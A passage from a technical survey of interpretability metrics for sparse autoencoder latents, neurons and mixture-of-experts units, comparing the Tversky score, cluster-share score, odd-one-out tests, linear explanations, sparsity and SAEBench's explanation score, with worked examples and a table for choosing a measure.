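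The paper proposes the Tversky score, which compares images by the SAE latents they activate and needs no encoder. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average on the training data. If A and B are the sets of latents active on two images, their similarity is

|A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B| + β|B \ A|)

The numerator counts the latents active on both images, and the last two terms count those active on only one. The paper sets α and β to 1. A latent's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it.

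Suppose a latent for wings is active on three images. The latents for beaks, feathers and sky are also active on the first image, those for beaks, feathers and branches on the second, and those for engines, runways and sky on the third. Counting the wings latent, the first two images share three of five latents, for a similarity of 0.60. The first and third share two of six, or 0.33, and the second and third share one of seven, or 0.14. The wings latent scores the average, 0.36, compared with 0.60 if it were active only on the two bird images.

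The score measures how consistent the surrounding content is, so the aeroplane lowers it even though "wings" describes all three images. For the same reason, a latent that responded to both beaks and branches could score well if the two usually appeared together.

The Tversky and MonoSemanticity scores agree most closely when the encoder has little built-in similarity. With DINOv3, their rank correlation across latents was above 0.75 for 16 of 18 SAEs, while with CLIP it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Even with DINOv3, the scores clearly disagreed on some latents. One latent responded to islands and musical instruments, and another to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. Their Tversky scores were low, at 0.12 and 0.05 respectively, while their MonoSemanticity scores were both around 0.3, with the second latent scoring higher.

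The paper also tested whether the scores predict how well researchers can delete a concept. For each SAE, it removed the latents that a classifier relied on most to recognise a class of images, and measured the drop in accuracy. With four latents removed, the correlation between an SAE's average Tversky score and the drop was 0.86 for CLIP and 0.88 for DINOv3, compared with 0.65 and 0.89 for the MonoSemanticity score. But SAEs with fewer active latents tended to have higher Tversky scores and larger drops, so sparsity could account for much of the relationship.

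### The share of activation from one cluster

If researchers already know how the inputs divide into groups, they can measure how much of a unit's activity comes from one group. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, do this for small networks trained on artificial data with 25 clusters. Their score for neuron j is

Mⱼ = E[hⱼ² | cluster c] / Σᵣ E[hⱼ² | cluster r]

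where hⱼ is the neuron's activation, E is the average over the inputs in a cluster, and c is the cluster that best matches the neuron's weights. A neuron equally active on all 25 clusters scores 0.04, and one active on a single cluster scores 1. Squaring the activations makes the score lenient towards weaker meanings. If a neuron's activation is 1 on one cluster, 0.5 on another and zero elsewhere, it scores 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

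Abedsoltan and colleagues call a neuron specialised if its weights point almost entirely in directions associated with one cluster. With GELU as the activation function, 78% of the important neurons were specialised, but only 46% of those got more than half of their squared activation from their own cluster. With ReGLU, a version of ReLU with an extra multiplication, 44% were specialised, and 96% of those met that threshold. Specialised weights don't guarantee selective activations. One likely reason is that inputs from every cluster vary along the directions used for prediction, so a neuron that follows one of these directions can also respond to other clusters.

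Outside artificial data, the result depends on how researchers divide the data into clusters, as does the divergence score for whole experts. If a neuron has two meanings that fall in the same cluster, the measure does not detect the difference. A neuron that responds to question marks scores badly when the clusters are subjects, because question marks appear across subjects.

### Odd-one-out tests

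For text, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) replaces the written description with examples. A person or language model sees five passages. Four activate the latent at strengths within the same tenth of its activation range, and the fifth is an intruder that activates only other latents. The prompt marks the active tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. The score is how often the judge finds the intruder, averaged over the tenths. Random guessing would score 20%.

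Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model. Their accuracy averaged 65%, rising to 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were mostly lower than the human scores and had a rank correlation of 0.85 with them, so it wasn't finding patterns people couldn't see.

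This test can give a polysemantic latent a good score. Suppose a latent has two equally common meanings and the judge recognises both. The four activating passages all share one meaning an eighth of the time and split into two pairs three-eighths of the time. In both cases, the judge finds the intruder because it is the only passage that matches no other. The other half of the time, three passages share a meaning and the fourth also matches no other, so the judge has to guess between it and the intruder and is right half the time. The expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4, or 75%, which is higher than the human average for real latents.

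A judge could spot the intruder 100% of the time even when a latent has two meanings, if one produces only strong activations and the other only weak ones, because each set of four passages would contain a single meaning. Paulo and Belrose can detect this with a variation in which all five passages activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different tenth of the activation range. If the latent only detects whether one thing is present, the judge should do no better than chance, which is 20%. With four passages from the strongest tenth and an intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time. Many latents therefore respond to something different at low strength, or to the same thing in a visibly weaker form.

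As in fuzzing, the marks may give away the answer, because active tokens are sometimes adjacent while randomly marked ones are usually scattered. Chen's fix, copying the marks from an activating passage, would work here too.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a faster method, which uses a small embedding model to test whether activating passages are more similar to each other than to inactive ones. The results were close to chance except in the strongest tenth, where the AUC was 0.64 to 0.70. The embedding model compares whole passages, without information about which token activated the latent.

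### Measures that allow several meanings

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues (2025) write several descriptions for a unit when one isn't enough. They score the quality of the descriptions separately from how well the descriptions capture distinct concepts in a polysemantic unit. Both scores are useful because a good description score alone doesn't show how many meanings the unit has.

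A plain list of meanings leaves out how strongly the unit responds to each one. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* adds this information by describing a neuron in an image model as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁P(dog | image) + w₂P(pet | image) + …

Each P is the probability that an image contains the concept, taken from human labels or from SigLIP's ratings. The method first fits weights for a large set of concepts, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a short explanation one concept at a time. At each step, it tries the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and keeps the one that most improves the prediction. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another concept would improve the prediction too little.

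The number of concepts doesn't directly measure polysemanticity. A neuron described by "dog" and "pet" may respond to one thing that neither word names exactly, while a neuron described by "dog" and "keyboard" probably responds to two unrelated things. A better test measures how much the prediction worsens when only the best concept is kept, and checks whether the other concepts are related to it.

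The paper fits the whole activation range because the strongest activations account for little of a neuron's total effect. It measured how removing each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 in turn changed the accuracy and loss on every image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Each top image matters more than an average one, but a measure that considers only the top images misses most of the neuron's effect.

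### What sparsity shows

Sparsity, or how rarely a unit is active, is the cheapest measure because it needs only the activations. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, use a closely related quantity. They also call it the monosemanticity score, but it has nothing to do with similarity:

φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here z is the neuron's activation on one input, and z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of its activations. The score measures how unusual the activation is. Wang and colleagues tested it on neurons that k-sparse probing had matched to known features. Scores were much higher on inputs with the matching feature than on other inputs.

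That result is expected for any selective neuron, whether or not it has other meanings. If a neuron has the same activation on a share π of inputs and zero on the rest, its score on the active inputs is

φ = (1 − π) / π

which depends only on how often the neuron is active. If it responds to Korean on 0.5% of inputs and to chess on another 0.5%, it scores 99. A neuron that responds only to question marks, on 5% of inputs, scores 19. The polysemantic neuron scores higher because both of its meanings are rare.

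Sparsity is still useful evidence about groups of units. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs with fewer active latents per token often have higher explanation scores. But a benchmark that includes sparsity in its score is not independent evidence of this relationship. *CE-Bench* (2025) adds a sparsity-based penalty to its interpretability score and sets the size of the penalty to maximise agreement with existing results, so some of that agreement comes from this tuning.

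### The explanation score within SAEBench

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues used it to evaluate more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The explanation score is one of its eight measures. The others test how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations, how well single latents match known concepts, and whether researchers can change one concept without disturbing others.

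The explanation score is the accuracy of a detection test, although *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) calls it average precision.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the explanation score generally rose as SAEs got wider, while measures of how well the SAEs separate concepts got worse for most designs. One cause may be feature absorption. A latent for words starting with S may fail to fire on a few of them, such as "snake", because a more specific latent already covers them. The description "words starting with S" would then be too broad but still score well, even though removing the latent wouldn't remove the concept. Matryoshka SAEs, which train a series of nested dictionaries, largely avoided this decline in concept separation.

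*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the benchmark using two damaged copies of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One has random weights but the same number of active latents as the original. The other keeps the encoder but shuffles the decoder, so each latent adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

| SAE | Explanation score | Change one attribute without affecting others |
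|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder left the explanation score unchanged because detection depends only on the encoder. Random weights lowered the score to 0.694, which is still high for an SAE that has learned nothing. The useful range of the score is therefore much narrower than its full scale.

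Averaging over 1,000 latents makes the explanation score repeatable. Across five runs on one SAE, its standard deviation was 0.004, and Chanin calculates that a difference of 0.016 between two SAEs would be reliable. However, the score is worse at telling SAEs apart than reconstruction error or a version of k-sparse probing with 113 datasets. Among four very different SAEs, the differences in explanation score were 1.8 times as large as the fluctuations during training, compared with 14 times for reconstruction error and 5 to 7 times for k-sparse probing.

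The benchmark's measures also agreed less when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs but 0.08 for four variants of one design. With so few SAEs, individual correlations are very rough, but the low average means researchers can't assume a small gain in explanation score will come with gains on other measures.

### When the measures disagree

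Measures based on similar tasks agree most closely. Paulo and Belrose compared human accuracy on the odd-one-out test with other scores for their 56 latents.

| Measure | Correlation with human odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Odd-one-out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing F1 | 0.69 |
| Detection F1 | 0.50 |
| Similarity between embedded passages | 0.48 |

Claude has an advantage because it did the same task as the people. Fuzzing may come next because it also marks the tokens. These figures support using a language model in place of a person for the odd-one-out test, but they don't show that the test is a better measure of monosemanticity than fuzzing.

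*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* has a clearer case of disagreement. Its SAE had 50 latents and was trained on vectors that a shopping recommender had learned for fashion products. The paper adapted the MonoSemanticity score to compare products by those vectors. Latent N3 had a coherent label, women's apparel, but the lowest score, 0.076, while the highest was 0.201.

The label describes the type of product, but the recommender's vectors reflect who buys it, so two dresses with different buyers can have the same label and very different vectors. The label is also broad. Women's products made up 53% of ordinary recommendations, so a list of them is weaker evidence of a specific role than a list of hiking boots would be. The study changed N3's activation only together with those of five other latents, so N3's own effect is unknown. Multiplying all six activations by 1.5 raised the share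 of women's products from 53% to 54%.

Other disagreements can also be informative. If a unit has a low explanation score but high odd-one-out accuracy, its inputs may share something that the explainer failed to describe. If the explanation score is high but the similarity score is low, the concept may be broad, or the description may list several meanings. Limiting the description to one concept helps distinguish these two cases. If both scores are high on the strongest inputs and low elsewhere, the unit may have a second meaning at lower strengths.

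### Choosing a measure

The table assumes that researchers have recorded the unit's activations, using a measure such as contribution length for a whole expert.

| Measure | What it needs | What it rewards | How a polysemantic unit could pass | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation score | Explainer and simulator | A description that predicts activation on each token | The description lists every meaning, or the test texts contain only one | Neurons, latents; experts with a chosen activity measure |
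| Detection and fuzzing scores | Explainer, scorer and a threshold for "active" | A description that identifies active texts or tokens | As for simulation | All three |
| Odd-one-out accuracy | A person or language model | Activating texts that resemble each other | The judge recognises each meaning, or each strength has its own meaning | Tested on latents; possible for all three |
| MonoSemanticity score | An encoder | Similar inputs, weighted by activation | Other meanings are weak, or the encoder treats unrelated inputs as similar | Neurons and latents; possible for experts |
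| Tversky score | The SAE's other latents | Inputs with similar surrounding content | Its meanings occur in the same contexts | Latents |
| Share from one cluster | Inputs sorted into clusters | Activity confined to one cluster | All its meanings fall in one cluster | Tested on neurons; possible for all three |
| Probe on one unit, or chess-board coverage | Inputs labelled with known concepts | A unit that identifies a known concept | Its other meanings are missing from the data, or the score uses only its best concept | Neurons, including those in experts; latents |
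| Feature dimensionality | Known features and their directions | Features that don't interfere | Perpendicular features share a neuron | Features within toy layers and experts |
| Divergence from the layer's average | Clusters of vocabulary | Unusual inputs or outputs | It has several narrow, unrelated roles | Experts |
| Multi-concept description | An explainer that can separate meanings | An accurate description of each meaning | The examples omit a meaning | Neurons and latents |
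| Linear explanation | A list of concepts, with labels or ratings | Weighted concepts that predict activation | Several unrelated concepts predict it well | Neurons in image models; possible for latents |
| Sparsity | Activations only | Rare activity | All its meanings are rare | All three |

For a single neuron or latent, a good choice is a simulation score with a one-concept description, together with an odd-one-out test that mixes weak and strong activations. Detection takes less compute, so it is more practical for comparing many latents. For an expert, the best option is detection with a short description and ordinary routed text.
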